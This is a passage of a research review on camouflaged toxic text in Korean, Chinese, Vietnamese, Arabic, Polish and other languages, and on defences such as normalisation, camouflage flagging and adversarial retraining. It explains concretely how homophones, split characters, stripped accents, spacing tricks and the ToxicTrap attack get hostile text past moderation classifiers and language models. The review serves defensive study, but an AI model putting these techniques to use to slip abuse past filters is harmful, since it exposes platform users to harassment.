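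The error rates in the table are the share of texts in each class that one detector, HateBERT, misclassified after training on KOTOX. HateBERT is an English model, an odd choice for Korean. Its F1 for toxic sentences was only 0.77 even on undisguised text, so camouflage probably didn't cause many of its errors.

Each text also combines several rules. Eight of the 17 rules are sound-based, and if the program drew rules evenly, about 85% of the texts would contain at least one sound-based change. The 0.27 is therefore close to an average for the whole test set, and most texts with inserted symbols also have altered sounds. The rates suggest that symbols and changes to spacing or syllable order make detection harder, but they can't show how much harder any one class would make it alone.

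Lee and colleagues also tested three detectors trained only on undisguised sentences, and all three did worse on disguised ones. The F1 of one, based on RoBERTa, fell from 0.92 to 0.70. The paper reports a larger fall for another, from 0.95 to 0.54, but lists a standard deviation of 0.48 over three runs for the 0.95. F1 can't exceed 1, so scores averaging 0.95 can't vary that much, and the average, the standard deviation or both must be wrong.

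Three native Korean speakers restored 500 disguised texts, and their versions scored 82 out of 100 for character overlap with the originals. A language model trained on KOTOX scored 36.

### Chinese: one sound, many characters

Mandarin has only about 400 syllables, or roughly 1,300 counting tones, but thousands of characters in everyday use. A writer can therefore replace a character with another that sounds the same or nearly the same. For example, 疫苗 (yìmiáo, "vaccine") could become 一秒 (yī miǎo, "one second"). Both new characters are ordinary, so the tokenizer processes them normally, as it does when an English writer swaps one whole word for another. Readers can recover the original by saying the phrase to themselves.

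Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this on large language models in *ToxiCloakCN*. They took 4,582 sentences from Chinese social media, half of them offensive, and replaced about 30% of the characters with homophones from a dictionary. In another version they replaced words with emoji, by meaning where possible and otherwise by sound. For example, a duck emoji (yā) could stand for the exclamation 呀 (ya). The table shows macro-F1 for four language models, which were given instructions in Chinese, and for COLDetector, a classifier built on BERT.

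| Detector | Original | Homophones | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLDetector | 0.625 | 0.582 | 0.615 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.666 | 0.649 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.640 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.691 | 0.669 | 0.649 |
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.727 | 0.754 |

Homophones lowered the scores of COLDetector and GPT-4o more than emoji did, and those of the other three models less. But the order reversed for GPT-4o when the researchers gave it instructions in English. Its loss on emoji rose from 0.042 to 0.143, more than twice its loss on homophones. All these models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

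The paper also reports that the score for a list of offensive words fell from 0.300 to 0.003 on homophones. The second figure can't be a macro-F1, because a list that flags nothing in a balanced dataset has a macro-F1 of about 0.33.

Substitutions generated from a dictionary are more predictable than those people make. For *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 real comments with sound-based replacements from the Chinese platform RedNote, half of them offensive and half harmless. One offensive comment literally says that a building is sheltered from the wind but sounds like "an idiot has gone crazy", and GPT-4o interpreted it as an ordinary description.

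GPT-4o missed 141 of the 250 offensive comments and wrongly flagged only 6 of the harmless ones. Detection was hardest when people replaced one Chinese character with another. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 0.57 on these comments, compared with 0.89 on those using Latin letters and 0.74 on those using digits, such as "4" (sì) for the similar-sounding word for "die". The figure for digits is based on only 32 comments. The dataset also has no undisguised versions of the comments, so some might have been missed even without the disguise.

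### Taking characters apart

Chinese characters also have visible parts. The character 加 ("add") consists of 力 and 口, and readers can reassemble it when the two are written side by side. A writer can also replace these parts with the Japanese symbols カロ, which look almost the same. This substitution is the Chinese counterpart of putting a Cyrillic letter into an English word.

In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve language models on both kinds of change. Two annotators who saw the altered characters without any context identified 99% of them. Of the posts the models had classified correctly in their original form, they still classified only 76% correctly after the changes. Overall accuracy fell by only 5 percentage points, because the models also correctly classified many altered posts that they had got wrong in the original form. Some of these reversals probably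 come from borderline posts, since human annotators often disagreed about the labels too.

Altering only the words that mattered for the decision turned 23% of the models' correct decisions into errors, and altering only the other words did the same to 18%. A larger effect from the important words was expected, but the difference is smaller than Aggarwal and Zesch's English results would suggest.

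In a smaller, more balanced set of posts, the models kept 84% of their correct decisions when Chinese characters were split into their parts and 76% when the text contained symbols from other scripts. When the models received the same posts as images, they kept 78% with split characters and 81% with symbols from other scripts. The resemblance between カロ and 加 is visible in an image but not in the character codes.

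### When the insult is only implied

A Chinese study from May 2026, *Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), separated the effect of disguise from that of indirect wording. The researchers trained a language model to write hostile comments, then to imply the hostility instead of stating it. Other models disguised the comments with homophones, emoji, swapped characters or traditional Chinese characters. One of the milder indirect comments is "His keyboard is probably busier than his brain", and its disguised version replaces "brain" with an emoji.

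The researchers counted only comments that a separate check had judged toxic. The table shows the share of these comments that each detector missed. Tencent and Baidu are commercial moderation services.

| Detector | First version | Indirect | Indirect and disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 84% | 90% | 92% |
| Baidu | 84% | 90% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 79% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56% | 67% | 69% |
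| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 65% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 45% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34% | 42% | 42% |
| Average | 60% | 68% | 69% |

Indirect wording raised the average miss rate by about nine percentage points, and disguise added only about one more. The comments already contained few obvious insults, so disguise had less to hide. It also lowered human ratings of the comments' naturalness from 4.20 to 3.59 on a five-point scale.

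The study doesn't report false alarms for these tests, so Qwen3 and DeepSeek may have caught more only because they flag more text overall. The commercial services also missed 64% to 90% of toxic posts from five existing datasets, which suggests they apply a narrower definition of toxicity.

The disguises behind the one-point average had different effects. Kang and colleagues reported separate results for GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen3, which missed an average of 64.1% of the indirect comments before any disguise. The average was 68.1% with homophones, 65.2% with traditional characters, 65.0% with swapped characters and 63.6% with emoji. Only homophones clearly helped comments evade detection, mostly because Qwen3's miss rate rose from 45% to 53%. The paper's text states that traditional characters worked best on Qwen3, but its table shows that homophones worked much better. The comparison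 is approximate because the set of comments judged toxic changed slightly after the rewriting.

### Accents, dots and borrowed letters

In English, a writer can disguise a word by adding accents, and a tokenizer that strips them recovers the original word. In Vietnamese, accents are part of the spelling: "ma" means "ghost", "má" means "mother" and "mà" means "but". Writers disguise Vietnamese words by leaving accents out, so stripping them would make the problem worse.

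Ha, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?*, tested four ready-made classifiers on tasks that included recognising hate speech, sentiment and emotion. Removing all accents lowered average macro-F1 by between 9.5 and 15.5 points out of 100, much more than typing errors or informal abbreviations did. But it also changed far more of the text. For JEV, the strongest classifier, the losses were:

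| Change | Characters changed | Loss of macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Accents removed | 18.3% | 9.5 |
| Typing errors | 4.9% | 3.1 |
| Informal abbreviations | 2.1% | 1.1 |

In each case JEV lost roughly half a point for every 1% of characters changed. Removing accents may therefore do so much harm mainly because Vietnamese has so many of them. People also leave accents out when they type in a hurry, so a filter can't treat their absence as suspicious. Polish has marked letters too, and Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, added text with altered accents to their classifier's training data.

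In Arabic, the letters for b, t, th and n can have the same basic shape and differ only in their dots. Rom and Bar (2021), in *Supporting Undotted Arabic with Pre-trained Language Models*, noticed that people on social media remove the dots to get past filters, and that most native readers can apparently still understand the text. The Arabic language model they tested had never learned the dotless letters, so its tokenizer turned many words into "unknown" tokens. Its score fell from 71 to 45 on a sentiment task and from 81 to 9 on finding names. The score for finding names probably fell further because that task requires a decision about every word, whereas a few intact words can reveal the sentiment of a sentence. Neither task involves offensive language, so the results don't show how many insults removing the dots would hide.

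Many scripts have look-alike letters, but some have more than others. Latin text can borrow from Cyrillic and Greek, and Korean can borrow from Latin, as when 야구 ("baseball") becomes OF구. Syllable inversion is similarly widespread. Romero-Vicente's Spanish "NACUVA" and the Korean "trip abroad" in the table above both use it, although it's easier to automate in Korean, where each syllable is already a separate character.

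### One detector in ten languages

These scores can't show whether Korean is easier to disguise than Chinese, because the datasets use different definitions of toxicity and the studies use different detectors and metrics. One study reports F1, while another reports missed comments or decisions that stayed correct.

Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) came closer to a fair comparison in *Multilingual HateCheck* by giving one detector similar tests in ten languages. They had trained it on tweets in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. Native speakers wrote the test sentences. The table shows the share of hateful sentences with altered spelling that the detector flagged in seven of the languages. The Hindi sentences use Latin letters.

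| Language | Letters swapped | Letters missing | Spaces removed | Spaces added | Leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 82% | 85% | 81% | 61% | 95% |
| French | 89% | 75% | 91% | 87% | 95% |
| German | 89% | 83% | 81% | 86% | 94% |
| Hindi | 88% | 74% | 88% | 90% | 88% |
| Italian | 76% | 69% | 91% | 77% | 86% |
| Polish | 69% | 73% | 72% | 58% | 72% |
| Portuguese | 94% | 86% | 95% | 83% | 95% |

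Breaking word boundaries, which was also very effective in the English experiments, was the most effective change in Dutch, German, Polish and Portuguese. In French, Hindi, Italian and Spanish, missing letters were more effective. The high scores need some caution because this detector flagged too much. In Hindi, it wrongly flagged at least 43% of the sentences in every harmless test.

Broken word boundaries still look like the most widespread weakness, but the 0.35 error rate for Korean is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because it covers a class that combines spacing changes with shuffled syllables. When Lee and colleagues had a language model restore the original sentences, spacing was one of the easiest of the 17 rules to undo and shuffling was one of the harder ones, so shuffling may account for much of the 0.35. Chinese normally has no spaces between words, so a writer can't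 remove them.

The difficulty of detecting sound-alikes seems to depend more on the language. They were the hardest technique for the language models in both of the newer Chinese comparisons, while in Korean the sound-based class had the lowest error rate. A Korean respelling often leaves an unusual syllable that a model can learn to recognise, whereas a Chinese homophone is an ordinary character with many other uses.

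Even in Mandarin, the disguise that is hardest to detect depends on the detector. The detector that Röttger and colleagues tested flagged 89% of hateful sentences with homophones but only 77% of those in pinyin, the standard Latin spelling of Mandarin. The newer language models that Guo and colleagues tested did best on Latin letters. Their training data probably included plenty of pinyin, while the older detector's hate-speech training data included no Mandarin.

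## Which defences work, and do they hold against unseen camouflage?

A platform can undo a disguise before the classifier reads the text, use a separate model to flag disguised words, or train the classifier on disguised examples. All three work fairly well against the camouflage their developers had in mind and less well against other kinds. Nearly all the tests use disguises made by a program, so they provide little evidence of how well the defences would work against real users.

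### Undoing the disguise

Normalisation converts disguised characters and spacing back to standard text. Some tokenizers already do a little of this, such as the one that strips accents for BERT. Górski and colleagues built a more thorough version for Baszta, their Polish safety classifier, which checks texts for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Their "canonicalizer" needs no training. It makes four kinds of repair before the classifier reads the text, shown here on an invented English example, "v 4 c c c 1 n е", which ends in a Cyrillic "е":

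1. It replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes with Latin letters, so the last letter becomes an ordinary "e".
2. It joins letters that someone has spaced out, giving "v4ccc1ne".
3. It shortens runs of repeated characters, giving "v4cc1ne" if the rule allows double letters.
4. It turns digits and symbols back into the letters they stand for, giving "vaccine".

The canonicalizer leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers alone, so that it doesn't turn a price or a date into letters.

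The researchers tested Baszta on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 harmful requests in Polish. Without any disguise, its macro-F1 was 0.496. The table shows the results under six attacks. For each request, Baszta decides whether each of five categories applies, so "changed" is a share of 2,600 decisions.

| Attack | Macro-F1 without | Macro-F1 with | Changed without | Changed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
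| Homoglyphs | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Leetspeak | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Added spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated characters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Accents stripped | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Heavy combination | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |

The canonicalizer recovered about 70% of the macro-F1 lost to leetspeak and reduced the number of decisions that leetspeak changed from about 185 to 62. It recovered all of the macro-F1 lost to homoglyphs, probably because each look-alike character has one obvious original. Leetspeak is more ambiguous, since "1" can stand for "i" or "l".

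The heavy combination was the hardest to undo, with only 54% of the loss recovered. One disguise may make another harder to reverse. For example, a "4" with a space on either side could look like a real number, which the canonicalizer is supposed to leave alone.

Changed decisions are a more stable measure than macro-F1 here. Only 4 of the 520 requests are vulgar and 18 are sexual, but each category counts for a fifth of the macro-F1 score, so a different decision on one vulgar request can shift the score noticeably.

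The canonicalizer doesn't restore missing accents because, without context, "sad" could be either the Polish word for "orchard" or "sąd" ("court") with its accent stripped. Stripping accents did little damage anyway.

These results probably make the defence look better than it is, because Górski and colleagues wrote both the disguises and the rules that reverse them. They acknowledge this, and say the test doesn't cover an attacker who adapts to the defence.

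The figures without the canonicalizer come from a classifier that already had some defence, because Baszta's training text included homoglyphs, leetspeak, altered accents and typing errors. The three attacks that match this training lowered macro-F1 by an average of 0.04, while added spaces and repeated characters, which were not in the training text, lowered it by an average of 0.14. This difference is consistent with training on some disguises giving limited protection against others, but the attacks may simply differ in strength.

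On HateCheck-PL, a Polish set of hateful and harmless sentences from other researchers, Baszta recognised only 41% of the hateful sentences with added spaces. Górski and colleagues built the canonicalizer partly in response to this result, but they don't report running it on those sentences, which would have been a more independent test.

### What normalisation can do to innocent text

Normalisation rewrites every post, including those without camouflage. A simple rule for leetspeak could turn "MP3" into "MPe". A rule that removes added spaces could join the letters in the Polish phrase "witaminy B i C" ("vitamins B and C"). Replacing Cyrillic letters with similar Latin ones could turn the Ukrainian word "вакцина" ("vaccine") into a mixture of two alphabets. Most of these changes would be harmless, but some could make an innocent post look offensive or hide a word that the classifier needs.

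The test on Gadzi Język can't show how often this happens, because the set contains no safe text. The homoglyph result is mildly reassuring, though. Once the canonicalizer had restored the Latin letters, its other steps ran on the original request, and no decisions changed. But these requests were in fairly standard Polish, with few of the product names, foreign words and odd spellings common in real posts.

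Baszta wrongly flagged 5.5% of safe texts in another dataset. Górski and colleagues don't mention using the canonicalizer in that test, so we can't treat the figure as the canonicalizer's false-alarm rate. To measure how many false alarms the canonicalizer adds, they would need to run the same safe posts through Baszta with and without it.

### Flagging disguised words

A platform can also leave the text unchanged and mark the words that look disguised. Huertas-García and colleagues trained a model on texts from pyleetspeak to do this. It labels each word as ordinary or as one of four types of camouflage: leetspeak, punctuation, a mixture of the two, or inverted syllables.

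One model handles English, Spanish, French, Italian and German. The researchers started from a multilingual language model they had already trained to judge how similar two sentences are in meaning, then trained it on about 271,000 camouflaged texts and tested it on another 33,558. Its weighted F1, an average in which larger classes count more, was 0.8795.

That average apparently leaves out ordinary words, which are so numerous and easy to label that including them would push it close to 1. The model scored 0.988 over all words together. The lower average is more informative for anyone who wants to find disguised words.

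The next table compares the multilingual model with models built for one language each.

| Language | Multilingual model | Single-language model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.813 | 0.783 |
| Spanish | 0.900 | 0.894 |
| French | 0.874 | 0.857 |
| Italian | 0.891 | 0.706 |
| German | 0.907 | 0.902 |

The multilingual model did better in every language, although the difference was small except in Italian. Its scores were lower on Wikipedia and general web text than on news commentary and TED talks. The researchers suggest that the cause was web addresses, program code and mathematical formulas, which contain many unusual symbols that are not camouflage.

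Inverted syllables were the hardest type to detect. "V4cun4" contains digits and "v.a.c.u.n.a" contains full stops, but "nacuva" contains only normal letters in a plausible order, so it could be an unfamiliar name, foreign word or technical term. The model therefore missed some inverted words and flagged some ordinary ones. It also had fewer examples to learn from, since pyleetspeak used inversion in only 10% of cases.

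The other common mistake was confusing the mix of leetspeak and punctuation with either one alone. This matters much less to a moderator, who mainly needs to know that someone has disguised the word.

The test's weakness is that pyleetspeak generated both the training and the test texts with the same settings, so the model may have learned the program's patterns of camouflage rather than people's. Huertas-García and colleagues also tried the model on some real examples but don't give a score for them. They also don't report how often the model flags words in ordinary social media posts, which contain emoticons, nicknames and gaming slang.

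A flag also doesn't establish that a post is harmful. Gamers write leetspeak for fun, so a platform that removed every flagged post would remove many harmless ones. The platform still has to work out what the disguised word is, either by normalising the text or by sending the post to a human moderator.

### Training on camouflaged text

Adversarial training trains the classifier on disguised text instead of removing the disguise. In *Camouflage is all you need*, Huertas-García and colleagues retrained BERT, mBART and Pythia on posts that pyleetspeak had disguised at all three of its difficulty levels. In the static version, they disguised the posts once before training. In the dynamic version, pyleetspeak generated new disguises during training, so the model trained on more variations. They tried each version with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training posts disguised.

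The table shows BERT's results on OffensEval's offensive tweets and Constraint's COVID-19 posts. "Clean" is macro-F1 on undisguised posts. "Familiar" is the average drop in macro-F1 on posts disguised with pyleetspeak, and "AugLy" is the drop on posts disguised with AugLy, a separate library that the researchers did not use in training.

| Training posts disguised | OffensEval: clean | Familiar | AugLy | Constraint: clean | Familiar | AugLy |
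|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.778 | 8% | 10% | 0.968 | 12% | 9% |
| 10%, static | 0.787 | 7% | 9% | 0.965 | 3% | 7% |
| 25%, static | 0.785 | 6% | 9% | 0.965 | 3% | 6% |
| 50%, static | 0.789 | 7% | 8% | 0.960 | 3% | 4% |
| 75%, static | 0.796 | 7% | 8% | 0.952 | 2% | 7% |
| 100%, static | 0.419 | | | 0.944 | 2% | 8% |
| 10%, dynamic | 0.783 | 7% | 10% | 0.963 | 4% | 6% |
| 25%, dynamic | 0.795 | 8% | 10% | 0.965 | 3% | 6% |
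| 50%, dynamic | 0.779 | 7% | 8% | 0.957 | 3% | 7% |
| 75%, dynamic | 0.795 | 6% | 7% | 0.957 | 2% | 6% |
| 100%, dynamic | 0.753 | 5% | 5% | 0.943 | 2% | 5% |

On Constraint, disguising 10% of the training posts reduced the average drop from 12% to 3%, and the drop at the hardest setting from 21% to 6%. The clean score fell by only 0.003. Disguising more posts reduced the drop slightly further but also lowered the clean score.

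Retraining helped much less on OffensEval, where most versions still lost 6% to 8%. The original BERT had less room to improve there, possibly because pyleetspeak tends to disguise topical words rather than insults. Most of the retrained models scored slightly higher on clean tweets, but gains this small could be due to chance.

BERT's results don't support Huertas-García and colleagues' conclusion that dynamic camouflage consistently gives better protection. On Constraint, the static and dynamic versions' average drops on familiar disguises differed by at most one percentage point at every share. On AugLy's disguises, the dynamic version did better at 100% (a 5% drop against 8%) but worse at 50% (7% against 4%). On OffensEval, dynamic training was clearly better only at 100%, where static training had failed completely. The opposite happened with Pythia on Constraint.

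### A small drop can come from a bad filter

Two retrained models scored no better than a filter that gives every text the same answer: BERT on OffensEval after static training at 100% (0.4189), and Pythia on Constraint after dynamic training at 100% (0.3436). Such a filter ignores the text, so camouflage can't lower its score. The researchers leave the score drops for these two models blank.

A small drop in score under camouflage can be misleading when the model barely works on clean text. After static training at 100%, Pythia scored 0.431 on clean OffensEval tweets, just 0.012 above what it would get by always giving the same answer, so it could hardly tell offensive tweets from harmless ones. Camouflage lowered its score by 1% or less, which would make it the most robust offensive-language detector in the study if judged by the drop alone.

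The problem also affects models that work reasonably well. According to the study's summary, adversarial training reduced BERT's average drop on offensive language to 5%. That figure comes from dynamic training at 100%, which also lowered the clean score from 0.778 to 0.753. The average score on camouflaged tweets was about 0.715 (0.753 × 0.95), practically the same as the original model's 0.716 (0.778 × 0.92). The drop was smaller only because the score started lower. Dynamic training at 75% was a better choice because it scored about 0.747 on camouflaged tweets, even though its average drop was 6%.

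Pythia is a more extreme example on Constraint. Static training at 100% reduced its average drop under camouflage from 10% to 1%, but its clean score fell from 0.938 to 0.794, a larger loss than the camouflage had caused. It then scored about 0.786 on camouflaged posts, well below the original model's 0.844.

Camouflage can't evade a filter that flags everything. Górski and colleagues found that Baszta flagged every safe text as crime when they set its thresholds using Gadzi Język alone. Choosing thresholds on a set that included safe text fixed this, but lowered macro-F1 on Gadzi Język from 0.700 to 0.496.

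Baszta also had no drop on an altered version of PL-Guard, a Polish safety benchmark. The researchers attributed this result to memorisation and excluded it because 765 of the 900 altered texts were in Baszta's training data.

### Do the retrained models cope with a different program?

The study used AugLy to test defences against unseen camouflage. On Constraint, retraining reduced BERT's drop on AugLy's disguises from 9% to between 4% and 8%, while its average drop on familiar disguises fell from 12% to between 2% and 4%. Some of the benefit therefore carried over to unseen camouflage, but much of it was specific to pyleetspeak. The best AugLy result, 4%, may be partly luck, because the versions retrained with slightly less or more camouflage lost 6% and 7%.

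The drop in score alone doesn't show whether a retrained model is better, so the next table gives the number of retrained versions of each model, out of ten, that scored higher on disguised posts than the original. These counts are a new calculation from the published clean scores and drops. Because the drops are rounded, some of the closest comparisons could be reversed.

| Model | Dataset | Better on familiar disguises | Better on AugLy's disguises |
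|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | OffensEval | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| BERT | Constraint | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| mBART | OffensEval | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| mBART | Constraint | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pythia | OffensEval | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Pythia | Constraint | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Adversarial retraining usually helped BERT handle AugLy's disguises, although often only slightly. It helped mBART on false news but not on offensive tweets. Pythia mostly did worse after retraining, largely because its scores on undisguised text fell. Adversarial training that protects one model on one dataset may therefore weaken another model.

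The results are also erratic. mBART's drop on AugLy-disguised tweets was 7% without retraining, 15% with half the posts disguised in advance, and 3% with a quarter disguised dynamically. It didn't rise or fall steadily with the amount of camouflage, so at least some of the variation is probably chance. Several training runs per setting would show how much. (mBART's two 100% versions have identical results on Constraint in every column, which suggests a copying error.)

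AugLy is a fairly easy test of unseen camouflage because it makes much the same kinds of edit as pyleetspeak. A retrained model that performs well on AugLy might still fail against techniques absent from its training, such as emojis or new code words. Researchers could test this by leaving one technique, such as syllable inversion, out of the training data and measuring the model's performance on that technique alone.

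### Training against several attacks at once

The strongest result on an unseen attack comes from *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, by Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues at Amazon (2023). The paper introduces ToxicTrap, an attack that aims to get toxic text classified as harmless. ToxicTrap ranks words by their effect on the classifier's score, then misspells them, inserts homoglyphs or replaces them with words of similar meaning.

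The ToxicTrap attack was used on a version of BERT that sorts tweets into hateful, offensive and neither. The classifier was then retrained either on examples from ToxicTrap or on examples from five other attacks, including DeepWordBug and TextFooler. The F1 and recall figures in the table are averages over the three classes.

| Training | ToxicTrap's success | F1 on clean tweets | Recall on clean tweets |
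|---|---|---|---|
| Original tweets only | 72% | 0.730 | 0.710 |
| With ToxicTrap examples | 11% | 0.738 | 0.723 |
| With examples from five other attacks | 6% | 0.685 | 0.641 |

The classifier trained on other attacks resisted ToxicTrap better than the one trained on ToxicTrap. However, only ToxicTrap's combination of edits was new to that classifier. One of its five training attacks, based on TextBugger, also inserts, deletes and swaps letters, uses homoglyphs, and replaces words using the same type of word vectors. Bespalov and colleagues suggest that such shared patterns explain the protection. Their result shows that training on a wide range of edits can protect a classifier against new combinations of those edits, but not that it would protect against a new kind of edit.

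The better protection also made the classifier worse at recognising ordinary tweets. If we treat average recall as the share of toxic tweets caught, the original classifier catches 71% of undisguised toxic tweets and about 20% of those disguised by ToxicTrap (71% × 0.28). The classifier trained on five attacks catches 64% of the undisguised tweets and 60% of the disguised ones. It would catch more toxic tweets overall only if roughly 15% or more of them were disguised.

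Ordinary users, who can't see the classifier's score, would get past the original classifier less often than ToxicTrap does, so the share of disguised tweets would have to be higher still. Training on ToxicTrap alone seems the better choice here, since it removed most of the attack's success without lowering the clean scores.

But the same training was much less effective on Jigsaw's collection of Wikipedia comments. ToxicTrap's success fell from 99% to 60% against a classifier that labels comments only as toxic or not toxic, and from 99% to 72% against one that assigns several labels. Clean F1 stayed about the same for both. The comments are longer than tweets, which gives the attack more words to try, and the classifiers used DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. The experiment can't show which difference mattered. Bespalov and colleagues tested the five-attack training only on tweets.

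Retraining made the remaining attacks harder to carry out. Against the first of the two Jigsaw classifiers, ToxicTrap needed an average of 104 queries per comment, up from 48, and changed 13% of the words, up from 7%. More changes probably make a message harder to read, so the attack's success rate understates the value of the defence.

### Retraining against word replacement

Normalisation can't undo a change from "vaccine" to "jab", because "jab" is a standard word. Retraining is the most promising of the three defences here. In *Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations*, Emmery and colleagues added their altered bullying messages to the training data, which raised the number of bullying examples from 4,789 to 28,148. They trained BERT on the original messages first, then briefly on the enlarged set.

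They repeated this with several sources of altered text and tested each retrained classifier on text from all of them. The table shows the share of altered bullying messages that BERT caught before retraining and after retraining on one of two sources. In the "hidden" method, a language model predicts a word that is hidden from it. In the "blurred" method, it gets partial information about the original word. BART is another language model, and EDA is a simple program that makes random changes and swaps in synonyms from WordNet.

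| Source of the altered test messages | Before retraining | Trained on BERT's hidden-word guesses | Trained on EDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, hidden | 39% | 59% | 36% |
| BERT, blurred | 42% | 60% | 40% |
| HateBERT, blurred | 44% | 61% | 42% |
| BART, hidden | 38% | 58% | 37% |
| EDA | 50% | 60% | 77% |

Training on words suggested by BERT transferred well to the other language-model methods in the table, raising detection of their substitutions by 17 to 20 percentage points. But it lowered the F1 on ordinary messages from 0.563 to 0.538. The retrained classifier caught a larger share of altered messages than the 54% of unaltered messages that the original caught. Together with the lower F1, this suggests that it became more likely to flag messages in general and raised more false alarms.

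The hidden-word method gave the best protection across sources, even though its substitutes preserved the meaning less well. Emmery and colleagues argue that varied training examples are more useful than ones that stay close to the original meaning. But an altered message keeps its "bullying" label even if the new words make it harmless, so some training examples may teach the classifier to flag innocent messages.

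Training on EDA raised detection by 27 points on EDA's own messages and lowered it slightly on every other source in the table. Emmery and colleagues describe EDA as inserting, swapping and deleting characters, but the version its creators published makes those changes to whole words. If the researchers used that version, training on one kind of word change failed to protect against another, and the result doesn't show whether training on misspellings helps against word replacement.

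Training on character-level camouflage probably does little to help a classifier against word replacements. It teaches the classifier how to handle the fragments of "v4cc1ne", but a replacement such as "jab" produces no fragments, and the classifier still has to learn what the new word means in that sentence. The experiment by Bespalov and colleagues doesn't settle this, because their five training attacks included both misspellings and word replacements. Training one classifier on DeepWordBug's misspellings alone and attacking it with TextFooler would test it directly.
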